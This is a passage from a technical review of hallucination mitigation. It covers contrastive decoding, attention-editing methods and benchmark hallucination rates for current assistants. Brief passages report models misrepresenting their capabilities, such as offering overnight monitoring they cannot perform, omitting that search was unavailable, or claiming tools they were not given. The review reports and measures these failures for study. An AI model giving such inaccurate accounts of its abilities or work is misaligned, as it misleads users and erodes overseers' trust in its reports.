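Neither of Yin and colleagues' explanations applies to the question-answering tests of context-aware decoding. Those tests used greedy decoding both with and without the contrast, and they asked for names or words rather than yes or no. Removing a document also removes all the information that decides the answer, whereas blurring an image leaves much of it. The case for contrast is therefore stronger for documents than for images, provided that the document is right and the model tends to ignore it.

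### Sharpness and agreement between layers

A related method uses signals from inside the model instead of comparing its predictions with those of a weaker version. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, found that correct answers tend to go with "sharper" activations in the internal vectors of the prompt's tokens. They measure sharpness with entropy, which is low for sharp activations, and use it to adjust the choice of the next token. The method improved TruthfulQA results by up to 8.6 points.

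This finding links hallucination with flatness in the model's internal activations rather than in its attention rows. The two can differ, because a head can attend evenly to a prompt in which only one token's vector points strongly towards the answer. The finding therefore doesn't settle the disagreement over flat and jagged attention.

In *Listen to the Layers*, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) propose CoCoA, a decoder based on how much a vector changes from layer to layer. They hypothesize that a model's representation stays stable through the middle third of the layers when the model recalls a fact successfully, but differs between layers when recall fails. This stability is also a form of smoothness, though across layers instead of across positions or generated tokens.

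The program uses greedy decoding until it reaches a point where at least two tokens pass a cutoff like the one in contrastive decoding. There it writes a short continuation, or span, from each candidate. For each span S, it averages the tokens' vectors at every middle layer and measures the disagreement between successive layers:

M(S) = (1/N) Σⱼ [1 − cos(Hⱼ, Hⱼ₊₁)]

Hⱼ is the average vector at layer j, cos is the cosine similarity, and N is the number of middle layers. Another version compares each middle layer with the final one. The program then keeps the span with the highest value of

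log p(S) − αM(S)

Suppose one span has a log-probability of −2.0 and a disagreement of 0.3, and another has −2.2 and 0.1. With α = 2, their scores are −2.6 and −2.4, so the less probable but more stable span ranks higher. A variant multiplies the penalty by −log p(S), so that it affects improbable spans more.

On TruthfulQA, this variant raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12.4 points over greedy decoding. The comparison with greedy decoding avoids the main weakness of the early image studies. But the variant beat DeCoRe, the best rival, by only 1.6 points, equivalent to about 13 of the 817 questions, and another language model judged the answers. The method wasn't the best for every Qwen 2.5 model. It also takes extra time because it has to generate several continuations at each uncertain point.

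CoCoA's approach partly conflicts with DoLa's. DoLa favors tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, on the assumption that the rise reflects added knowledge. The version of CoCoA that compares the middle layers with the final one penalizes a large change across roughly the same layers. Both could still work, since a token's probability can rise sharply while the average vector of a whole span changes little. But a large change between layers can't by itself be a reliable sign of either truth or hallucination.

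## Changing attention while the model writes

Contrastive decoding usually corrects a model's scores after the last layer, when attention has already been computed. Other methods change attention itself, or use it to decide which words to favor. They don't retrain the language model, and neither does KVSmooth, which averages keys and values in the cache. Most of the evidence for them comes from image captions. Of the methods below, only Guided Attention Map Editing and Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding were designed for text documents.

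### Penalizing summary tokens

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *OPERA* that many hallucinations in image descriptions begin within about ten tokens of a token that all later ones attend to strongly. This token, which appears as a bright column in the attention matrix, is often a period or quotation mark with little meaning of its own. The researchers suggest that the model collects information from earlier text in these "summary tokens" and then relies on them instead of the image, so that after mentioning a road it adds cars that aren't there.

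As evidence, they split long descriptions at the summary tokens and found more hallucinations in the later segments. But image descriptions tend to get worse towards the end anyway, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the summary tokens.

Their method, OPERA, builds on beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel (five here) and outputs the one with the best total score. OPERA lowers the score of candidates whose attention contains a strong column. Within a window of recently generated tokens, it takes the largest weight ωᵢⱼ that any head puts on token j when processing token i, and calculates

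φ = maxⱼ Πᵢ (50 ωᵢⱼ)

It then subtracts φ from the candidate's logits. Five weights of 0.04 in a column give a product of 2⁵ = 32, whereas five weights of 0.01 give 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The penalty therefore mostly affects tokens that keep drawing attention for several steps.

A column becomes visible only after several more tokens, and by then every candidate may contain the error. Unlike ordinary auto-regressive decoding, OPERA can therefore go back. If the strongest column stays on the same token for at least 15 recent steps, OPERA returns to that token and picks a different continuation.

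The main test used 500 photographs, models with 7 billion parameters and descriptions of up to 512 tokens. Each cell gives CHAIRs and then CHAIRi, in percent:

| Model | Greedy | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 / 23.7 | 55.6 / 15.8 | 46.4 / 14.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 / 9.9 | 30.6 / 9.5 | 26.2 / 9.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 / 14.7 | 48.8 / 13.9 | 44.6 / 12.8 |
| Shikra | 55.8 / 15.4 | 50.4 / 13.3 | 36.2 / 12.1 |

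Shikra improved a lot with OPERA, but LLaVA's CHAIRs was almost the same as with greedy decoding. Compared with beam search, CHAIRi fell by at most 1.6 points. Descriptions also became slightly shorter, which Huang and colleagues attribute to fewer hallucinations. The descriptions may also have lost some real objects, which is hard to check without recall figures. Text quality held up, since GPT-4 rated the grammar of LLaVA's descriptions 9.54 out of 10 with both beam search and OPERA. Gains on POPE's yes-or-no questions were marginal because a short answer ends before a column can form.

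OPERA seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who reduced hallucination by strengthening attention to recent output. Both methods could work if the harm comes from relying on one recent token rather than from attending to recent text in general. OPERA computes its penalty over a window that leaves out the image, so the penalty doesn't depend on whether the image lost attention.

### Reserved positions in the causal mask

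In *Seeing Far and Clearly*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also blame uninformative tokens that draw too much attention, including patches of image background. They trace this to the rule that each row of attention weights must sum to one, which also helps to explain attention sinks. They add that the usual way of encoding position makes attention to the image fade as the text gets longer.

FarSight modifies the causal mask. It sets the scores of later positions to −σ, −2σ, −3σ and so on, instead of minus infinity. Softmax then runs over the whole row, and FarSight sets the weights on later positions to zero before blending the values. No information from later positions reaches the output, but the remaining weights can add up to less than one.

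Suppose σ is 0.8 and a row has two available tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, followed by two reserved positions. The available tokens get weights of 0.82 and 0.11, and the program discards the other 0.07. An ordinary mask would give them 0.88 and 0.12. In both cases the first token has about 7.4 times the weight of the second, so the reserved positions shrink the head's output but don't move any weight from a comma to the image.

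The newest token has no later positions in the matrix, so the formula leaves its row unchanged. Any benefit must come either indirectly, through changes to earlier rows, or from the published pseudocode, which also multiplies the real scores by σ. The experiments set σ to 0.8, so this multiplication is equivalent to a softmax temperature of 1.25 and flattens every row. Testing the multiplication alone would show how much of the effect it explains.

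On image captions, FarSight lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 48.0% to 41.6%, but its CHAIRi only from 13.9% to 13.2%. OPERA scored 45.2% and 12.7% in the same comparison. If captions simply mentioned fewer objects, we would expect a large drop in CHAIRs and a small one in CHAIRi, and the comparison doesn't include recall. However, LLaVA's score on a test with more open-ended questions about images rose from 72.5 to 74.7, which is some evidence against a general loss of detail. FarSight also raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy on questions about short videos from 64.8% to 66.2%. Tang and colleagues say the method adds no inference time.

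### Editing attention to a document

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, first tried a simple way to make a model attend more to its source. Before softmax, they added η/i to the score of the i-th token in every head, where η sets the strength. They tested this on Llama 2 7B's summaries of XSum news articles, using ROUGE-1 to measure word overlap with a reference summary. The score rose from 0.240 to 0.242 with η = 1, but fell to 0.228 with η = 2 and 0.083 with η = 5.

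This addition also favors the earliest tokens. With η = 1, the first token's score goes up by 1 and the hundredth token's by 0.01. The first token is often an attention sink, so a token that contains nothing from the article may get much of the extra weight.

Their full method, Guided Attention Map Editing (GAME), intervenes only when a classifier flags a problem. The model writes a short stretch of text, and a classifier like the one in Lookback Lens scores it from each head's lookback ratio. If the score is too low, the model rewrites the stretch with the attention weights

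softmax(s + ηΔb)

where s contains the original scores, b contains the values 1/i, and Δ is 1, 0 or −1 for each head. Heads with Δ = 1 attend more to the source, and heads with Δ = −1 attend less. The program gets Δ from the gradient of the classifier's score, which shows whether raising a head's lookback ratio would make the text look better supported. After a limited number of attempts, it keeps the best version.

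The edits can't direct a head to the particular date or name that the model got wrong. The classifier is a logistic regression, so the gradient for each head always has the sign of that head's fixed coefficient. Apart from a cutoff that excludes small gradients, Δ is therefore the same for every flagged passage.

Even so, GPT-4o found hallucinations in 410 of 1,000 XSum summaries with GAME, compared with 510 with greedy decoding. Lookback Lens achieved nearly the same improvement on XSum by drawing eight continuations at a time, but Wang and colleagues report that GAME is seven times as fast as the best earlier methods. On trivia questions with supporting documents, GAME raised the share of responses containing the right answer from 83.8% to 86.8%. This suggests that GAME didn't just make the model vaguer, since a vague response would not have counted as correct. The XSum test can't rule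 that out, because a summary can avoid hallucination by leaving facts out.

They used the same classifier, trained on Llama 2 text, for Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and reported a comparable effect. This is surprising because Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that Lookback Lens was barely better than guessing on models it hadn't been trained on.

### Using attention to promote words from a document

Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding (DAGCD) uses the model's attention to change the next-token probabilities, without changing the attention itself. In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that models answered incorrectly even though a document in the prompt contained the answer. In 66% of these cases, the first token of the right answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens.

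To find such tokens, they trained a logistic regression on how each head divides its attention within the document. With only 100 training examples, it distinguished answer tokens from other document tokens with an AUROC above 0.96. The examples came from questions that the models answered correctly only when they had the document, so the score shows that attention marks the answer when the model uses the document successfully. The classifier may be less accurate when the model is about to make a mistake.

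For each of the ten most probable tokens, the program calculates

new score = p + αHu

Here p is the token's normal probability, H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities as a fraction of its maximum, and u is the token's share of the support from attention. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.3, with H = 0.3 and α = 2. If attention gives the right token a share of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1, the right token scores 0.78 and the wrong one 0.56, so the model picks the right token. When the model is nearly certain, H is close to zero and the scores hardly change.

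The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over seven sets of questions:

| Model | Greedy | Context-aware decoding | DAGCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1 | 42.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.7 | 49.0 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.6 | 39.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 57.8 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 59.9 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 57.0 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

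The base models improved by 5 to 13 points, but the three assistants improved by 2 points or less. The method also lost some right answers. On TriviaQA, for example, Llama 2 7B Chat's score dropped from 71.7% to 69.2%. The method needs one pass through the model per token, so it should be nearly as fast as greedy decoding.

Context-aware decoding did worse than greedy decoding in all six models, sometimes only slightly and sometimes by a lot, although Shi and colleagues had found large gains with an early Llama. Differences in prompts or in the strength of the contrast might explain this, but the result still weakens the case for using contrastive decoding with documents. DAGCD, like context-aware decoding, would promote words from a mistaken document as readily as words from a correct one. The tests could not reveal this problem because every question came with a document that contained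 the expected answer.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

Attention Contrastive Decoding (ACD) moves the subtraction in contrastive decoding from the logits to attention. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logits*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, run a vision-language model on the original image and on a version with added noise, as visual contrastive decoding does. In every head, they compare the newest token's two attention rows. The simplest form of the method replaces the original row with

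(1 + α)A − αA′

where A is the row for the original image and A′ the row for the noisy one. Differential Transformer also subtracts attention maps, but it learns to do so during training, whereas ACD imposes the subtraction on a finished model.

In 500 photographs with captions, about 32% of positions received less attention when the image was noisy, and the other 68% received the same amount or more. Chen and colleagues interpret the first group as real content that the noise hides and the rest as likely sources of hallucination. They argue that subtracting everywhere would penalize the real content, so they add a mask:

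(1 + α)A − αMA′

M is 1 where the noisy image draws more attention than the original and 0 elsewhere. With α = 0.2, a row of three positions might change as follows:

| Position | Original image | Noisy image | Subtraction everywhere | Subtraction with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The example shows a problem with their reasoning, because subtracting everywhere doesn't penalize real content. It already raises the weight of any position that gets more attention from the original image. The mask raises that weight further, and the row now adds up to 1.06. At this α, a weight also becomes negative if noise makes it more than six times as large. The model wasn't trained with rows that have negative weights or don't add up to 1.

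The 68% is also weak evidence that these positions are misleading. Both rows sum to one, so when noise takes weight from a few strongly attended positions, that weight must go to other positions. In another check, positions where the original image drew more attention had 74.2% of their attention on real objects and 12.5% on "hallucinated regions", while the other positions had 18.7% and 61.3%. This seems to support the mask, but it isn't clear how an object absent from the image can have a region in it.

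Chen and colleagues write "VCD+ACD" for the version that uses a noisy image, although ACD replaces the logit subtraction of visual contrastive decoding (VCD) entirely. These are its results on image captions, in percent:

| Model and method | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, sampling | 54.1 | 18.5 | 73.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD | 51.8 | 16.2 | 76.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ACD without mask | 52.1 | 15.6 | 77.4 |
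| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ACD | 51.0 | 14.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, sampling | 23.2 | 8.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VCD | 22.6 | 8.4 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ACD | 20.8 | 7.3 | 49.1 |

Recall rose in both models, so ACD didn't achieve this by leaving out real objects. But CHAIRs improved by only 2 to 3 points compared with sampling, the weak baseline that Yin and colleagues criticized in earlier work. With greedy decoding, Chen and colleagues report 50.5% for ACD and 51.6% for visual contrastive decoding, but they give no figure for plain greedy decoding.

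Their POPE results also show the familiar shift towards answering yes. On the adversarial questions, LLaVA with ACD recognized 87.1% of the objects that were present, compared with 72.7% under ordinary sampling. But the share of its yes answers that were correct fell from 83.1% to 74.8%. These figures imply that it answered yes to about 58% of the questions instead of 44%, and its accuracy didn't improve.

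Another analysis splits the captions by whether the unmodified model had hallucinated. CHAIRi was 8.2% with visual contrastive decoding and 4.5% with ACD when it had not, and 23.0% and 22.6% when it had. Most of ACD's advantage over visual contrastive decoding therefore comes from adding fewer hallucinations to captions that had none, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the 4.5% may be due to chance, because the unmodified model would also make some errors if it sampled new captions for the same images.

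### The claim of smoother output

Chen and colleagues call ACD's output distribution smoother, meaning closer to the model's normal next-token probabilities. This describes the output rather than the attention matrix, so it differs from all five meanings of smooth attention. They measure it with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. Over 500 images, the average distance from the normal probabilities was 0.131 with ACD and 0.653 with visual contrastive decoding. KL divergence, another measure, was only 11% lower with ACD.

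ACD produced fewer hallucinations than visual contrastive decoding while changing the probabilities less, which is an advantage. But a small change isn't an advantage by itself, because ordinary decoding doesn't change the probabilities at all.

The theoretical argument is weaker than the measurement. Chen and colleagues calculate that two attention rows can differ by at most √2, while the logits in LLaVA can differ by up to about 1,280. These limits apply to different quantities, and the edited attention still has to pass through the rest of the model before it becomes logits. Chen and colleagues concede that they have no general guarantee for those steps. They also count it in ACD's favor that the method avoids severe changes in the ranking of tokens, but greedy decoding can correct a wrong token only if the ranking changes.

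The evidence on text quality is more persuasive, at least as a comparison with visual contrastive decoding:

| Method, LLaVA-1.5-7B | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | Coherence, judged by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.266 | 0.094 | 0.92 |
| VCD | 0.231 | 0.054 | 0.86 |
| ACD | 0.266 | 0.096 | 0.98 |

CIDEr and BLEU-4 measure overlap with captions written by people, so only the last column measures coherence directly. Malformed answers are clearer evidence of a problem. With visual contrastive decoding, Qwen3-VL-8B produced endless loops or garbled text in 12.8% of its answers on POPE and 69.2% on MME, another yes-or-no benchmark. With ACD, it produced none. The 4-billion-parameter version rarely produced such answers with either method, so the high rates may be specific to one model.

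### A contrast in a single pass

ACD has to process two images, which takes 0.493 seconds per POPE question, compared with 0.276 for ordinary decoding and 0.537 for visual contrastive decoding. Jo, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, avoid the second run. In each layer, they calculate the newest token's attention output once as usual and once with the image tokens masked, reusing the same queries, keys and values. They then add the difference, multiplied by γ, to the normal output:

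O + γ(O − O_text)

If a head gives the image a share m of its attention, the formula has the same effect as raising that share to (1 + γ)m and reducing the weights on text to match. In LLaVA-1.5, the image gets about 10% of the attention on average, so γ = 2.4 would raise its share to about a third.

Masking the image doesn't fully remove its influence, because the text tokens have already absorbed information from it in earlier layers. Jo and colleagues therefore drop the part of the correction that points along the text-only output, so that the correction adds information from the image without weakening what the text contributed. For example, if the normal output is (1.8, 0.3) and the text-only output is (2, 0), the difference is (−0.2, 0.3). They keep only (0, 0.3), so with γ = 2 the result is (1.8, 0.9) instead of (1.4, 0.9).

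With greedy decoding and captions of up to 128 tokens, guidance lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 56.2% to 21.0% and its CHAIRi from 18.3% to 4.8%. The baseline figures may be too high, because in another experiment in the same paper, CHAIRi was 12.1% for the unmodified model and 12.8% with the weakest guidance reported for all layers. A drop in CHAIRi from about 12% to 5% would still be the largest for LLaVA among the methods in this section. On the newer LLaVA-NeXT 7B, with a limit of 512 tokens, CHAIRs fell less, from 31.2% to 25.2%.

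Some correct details disappeared with the false ones. On POPE's random questions, the share of present objects that LLaVA recognized fell from 89% to 80%, and its overall accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.3%. On the adversarial questions, its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.2%. Captions also get worse if γ is too high. F1 peaked at 79.3% with γ = 1.9, then fell to 74.4% at the chosen setting of 2.4 and to 51.8% at 3.0, where captions were about a third of their usual length. Jo and colleagues chose γ using the same caption test on which they reported their results.

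The four caption methods all used LLaVA-1.5-7B, but their scores are not directly comparable:

| Method | Ordinary decoding | CHAIRs, ordinary | CHAIRs, with method | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA | Greedy | 45.0 | 44.6 | Five texts in parallel, plus rewriting |
| FarSight | Greedy | 48.0 | 41.6 | None, according to Tang and colleagues |
| ACD | Sampling | 54.1 | 51.0 | 79% more time |
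| Attention-space guidance | Greedy | 56.2 | 21.0 | 19% more time |

The ordinary scores differ by 11 points, which is larger than the gain from three of the four methods. Guidance added 19% to the time per caption, but the captions were also shorter, so the time per word rose by a larger proportion, from about 0.03 to 0.05 seconds. Applying guidance only in the first eight layers added 5% to the time per caption and still lowered CHAIRi to 7.3%.

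Jo and colleagues' results also bear on the proposal that unsmooth attention goes with hallucination. Without the step that removes the text direction, guidance multiplies all the image weights in a row by the same factor. The roughness measures of Qi and colleagues and of Cao and colleagues grow with total weight, so such a row would score as rougher over the image. Yet this version of guidance lowered CHAIRs to 30.4% and CHAIRi to 8.8%, so the amount of attention on the image seems to matter more here than how smoothly it is spread. Researchers would need to measure roughness throughout the model before and after guidance to confirm this, because each edit also changes the scores in later layers.

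## Hallucination in the models people use now

Researchers tested most of these methods on open models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, which dates from 2023. The best-known assistants of late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't inspect the attention in these models, so they can only count mistakes, and the result depends heavily on the test. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, an independent test put its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59%. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

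### Wrong answers and unanswered questions

The 59% comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. The testing company Artificial Analysis developed it to measure both how much models know and how often they guess. The results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives this formula:

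hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate describes only how a model handles questions it doesn't get right. Answering "I don't know" lowers the rate. The technology news site The Decoder explained when the benchmark was new that a high rate is a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

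Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra. The older Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly. If Astra did at least as well, it answered at most about 19% of all the questions incorrectly.

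A model can become more accurate and still have a higher hallucination rate. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6% for Fable 5, compared with 67.2% and 72.6% for Fable 5.1. For every 1,000 questions, that comes to:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 654 | 672 |
| Wrong | 220 | 238 |
| Partial or not attempted | 126 | 90 |
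| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Right minus wrong, as a percentage | 43.4 | 43.4 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5. It gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, as if it had attempted 36 extra questions with an even chance of getting each one right.

The rate rose by nine points partly because it is the share of errors among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and that group shrank. The rate can rise without any new errors. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and declines the other 200. Its rate is 200 out of 400, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 100 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes the same 200 errors, but its rate rises to 200 out of 300, or 67%.

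The last row of the table shows the benchmark's net score, on which the two models tie. The score deducts one point per error, as Kalai and colleagues recommend for a confidence threshold of 50%, so it doesn't reward wild guesses in the way they criticize. For a threshold of 90%, the deduction would be nine points per error. Fable 5 would then score −133 and Fable 5.1 −147, both lower than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question.

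Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses a third rule for the company's general index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%. With those weights, Fable 5 would lead Fable 5.1 by about a quarter of a point. Whether Fable 5.1 is an improvement therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the user.

Google's Gemini 4 models guess much less. In the version 1.1 results from before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 were added, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon also had the highest net score, 54, compared with 46 for Fable 5.1. These figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. If nine points were deducted for each error, Carbon would still be above zero, at about 17. Argon made very few errors but did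 not have one of the top three net scores, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

A very low hallucination rate may just mean that a model can answer few questions correctly and declines the rest. The lowest rate on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little factual knowledge.

The hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% to 4% in about a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead soon afterwards, had a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, but this can hardly explain the fall, because right answers don't count in the rate. Other developers' rates have not fallen steadily. Anthropic's Claude Opus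 5 reached 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain, according to The Decoder. Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Fable 5.

### The developers' own figures

OpenAI's 4.2% hallucination score for GPT-6 Astra probably has little to do with facts about the world. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that score on an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. It also describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The benchmark scores differ by about the same factor, so this is very likely the same test. An error would then be something like offering to monitor a website overnight without being able to do so.

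The figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that on launch day Astra's rate dropped from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the next evening both were back at their original values. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test setup. That is a lot of variation for a rate of 4%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the accompanying safety report barely describes the test and doesn't give the number of items.

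That report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers ordinary factual errors separately. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model. It then measured how many of Astra's responses contained any factual error and how many repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the rates are much higher than in everyday use.

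The choice of conversations may also favor the newer model. If some of the flagged mistakes were Sol's own, Sol would tend to do badly on those conversations. Another model that was just as unreliable overall would make some of its mistakes elsewhere, so it would look better on this test. A random sample would avoid this problem but contain fewer errors to count.

Other announcements give only a relative improvement. *Reading OpenAI's '52% Fewer Hallucinations' Claim* discusses OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged. A cut of about half could mean a drop from 20 false claims per hundred to 10, or from 2 to 1. A law firm deciding whether to check every answer needs to know the actual rate.

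Anthropic tests Claude for what it calls input hallucinations, in which the model misrepresents its own context, for example by claiming to have a tool that it wasn't given or describing the contents of a missing attachment. Another test uses questions with a false premise, which the model should reject. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

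Input hallucinations are closer to the subject of the attention research than the factual recall that AA-Omniscience measures. The prompt shows which tools and files the model has, so a claim about a nonexistent tool is a contextual hallucination. In principle, a failure to attend to the tool list could cause it.

### Errors in document summaries

Summaries are a more familiar test of contextual hallucination. Vectara, which sells search technology, has models summarize documents and uses a program to check the summaries for statements the documents don't support. The software company CodingFleet collected results from this test for models available in May 2026. GPT-5.4 Mini had a hallucination rate of 5.5%, GPT-5.5 had 9.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 12.0%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

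These rates are far below the 70% that Maynez and colleagues found in 2020, although the documents and judging methods differ. Answering "I don't know" hardly matters here, because the model is given all the information it needs.

The ranking also differs from the one for factual recall. Opus 4.7 did worse than both OpenAI models on summaries but had the second-best net score on AA-Omniscience at the time. GPT-5.4 Mini, judging by its name the smallest of the three, gave the most faithful summaries. One possible reason is that a large model has stored more facts that it could add to a summary, and the checker counts an addition as an error even if it is true. Three models are too few to establish this.

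### Search, abstention, reasoning and checking

A model with web search can look up an answer instead of relying on memory. For GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, OpenAI reported that up to 10.9% of responses contained incorrect information with browsing turned off and up to 5.8% with it turned on. This is a large improvement, but more than half of the errors remained. The model may find a page that is wrong, or it may fail to use the right one, as Llama 2 often did in the tests by Sun, Zang and colleagues.

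Access to search also makes a new kind of false claim possible. OpenAI gave its models a task that would normally require a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message failed to mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Abstention can lower a model's hallucination rate without adding to its knowledge. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* showed that training can teach a model to abstain mostly where it would have been wrong. The Gemini 4 models' low rates mean they decline most of the questions they can't answer correctly, though how Google achieved this can't be inferred from the scores.

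Declining questions also loses some right answers. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 had the same factual knowledge and differed only in how readily they answer. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 would then answer about 27 that Carbon declines, and get 9 or 10 of those right. A researcher looking for leads might welcome the extra answers, but a nurse checking a dose would not. In reality the models' knowledge must differ too, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

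Longer reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer or notice a contradiction, as with GPT-4's false factorizations. But it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday, and scores on factual recall barely change with more reasoning. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly at its highest reasoning setting and 67% at the next one down. On the earlier list, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at "xhigh", which allows more reasoning.

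Reasoning might increase hallucination in summaries. CodingFleet reports that reasoning modes make hallucination two to three times as common in every family of models it examined. The claim needs better support than a company's blog post, but it has a plausible explanation. A model that reasons about a document draws conclusions from it, and a strict checker will mark a conclusion as unsupported if the document doesn't state it.

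The improvement from Sol to Astra on flagged conversations can't all be due to longer reasoning either, because according to OpenAI the improvement was particularly pronounced at very low reasoning settings. Something in the training must have made the model's quick answers more reliable.

Checking has a practical advantage over the attention-based detectors because it needs only the text. A user can ask a second model to compare an answer with its source, or ask the same model about one claim in a new conversation. GPT-4 rejected most of its own snowballed claims when asked about them in a new conversation. Asking the same model again doesn't help if it is consistently wrong about the claim, because it will approve its own mistake.

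Some benchmarks now include such a check in their grading. A legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal-software company Harvey compares every document a model produces with the source files. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria. This removes the incentive for developers who care about their score on this test to let a model fill a gap in a contract with an invented clause.

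OpenAI's public account of GPT-6 Astra doesn't attribute its lower error rate to a new decoding method. The system card's training section describes filtered data and reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to try different strategies and recognize its mistakes. Neither that section nor the hallucination section mentions contrastive decoding or changes to attention. The omission is weak evidence about what OpenAI does, since developers disclose little about the decoding methods in their products.

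Developers have some reasons to prefer other remedies. Visual contrastive decoding is slow and did worse than greedy decoding in several tests. Context-aware decoding has a stronger record, but it tends to repeat a document's mistakes, which is a serious drawback for a product that reads web pages.

### Whether results from small models carry over

Most attention experiments used models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience is strongly related to size among models whose parameters are public. Larger models therefore make a different mixture of errors, not just fewer of them, because they store facts that a small model has to guess.

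The research may still be just as relevant to large models. The commitment failures that Yeom and colleagues studied made up a larger share of mistakes in large models than in small ones. If the model had the answer in many of those cases, decoding methods that promote it could correct a larger share of a large model's mistakes, but most of the cases were ambiguous.

Instruction tuning seems to reduce the benefit of these decoding methods. Context-aware decoding and Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding both helped instruction-tuned models much less than they helped base models, probably because the tuning had already corrected much of the tendency to ignore the document they are given. Current assistants have had far more of this training than the models in those studies.

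Progress is clearer on long texts, where newer models have largely overcome an earlier weakness in at least one task. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a model must find one of several similar passages in a long conversation and repeat it. With eight such passages in 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At half that length, Astra scored 100%. The small retrieval model that Gollapudi and colleagues trained almost always failed at a million tokens.

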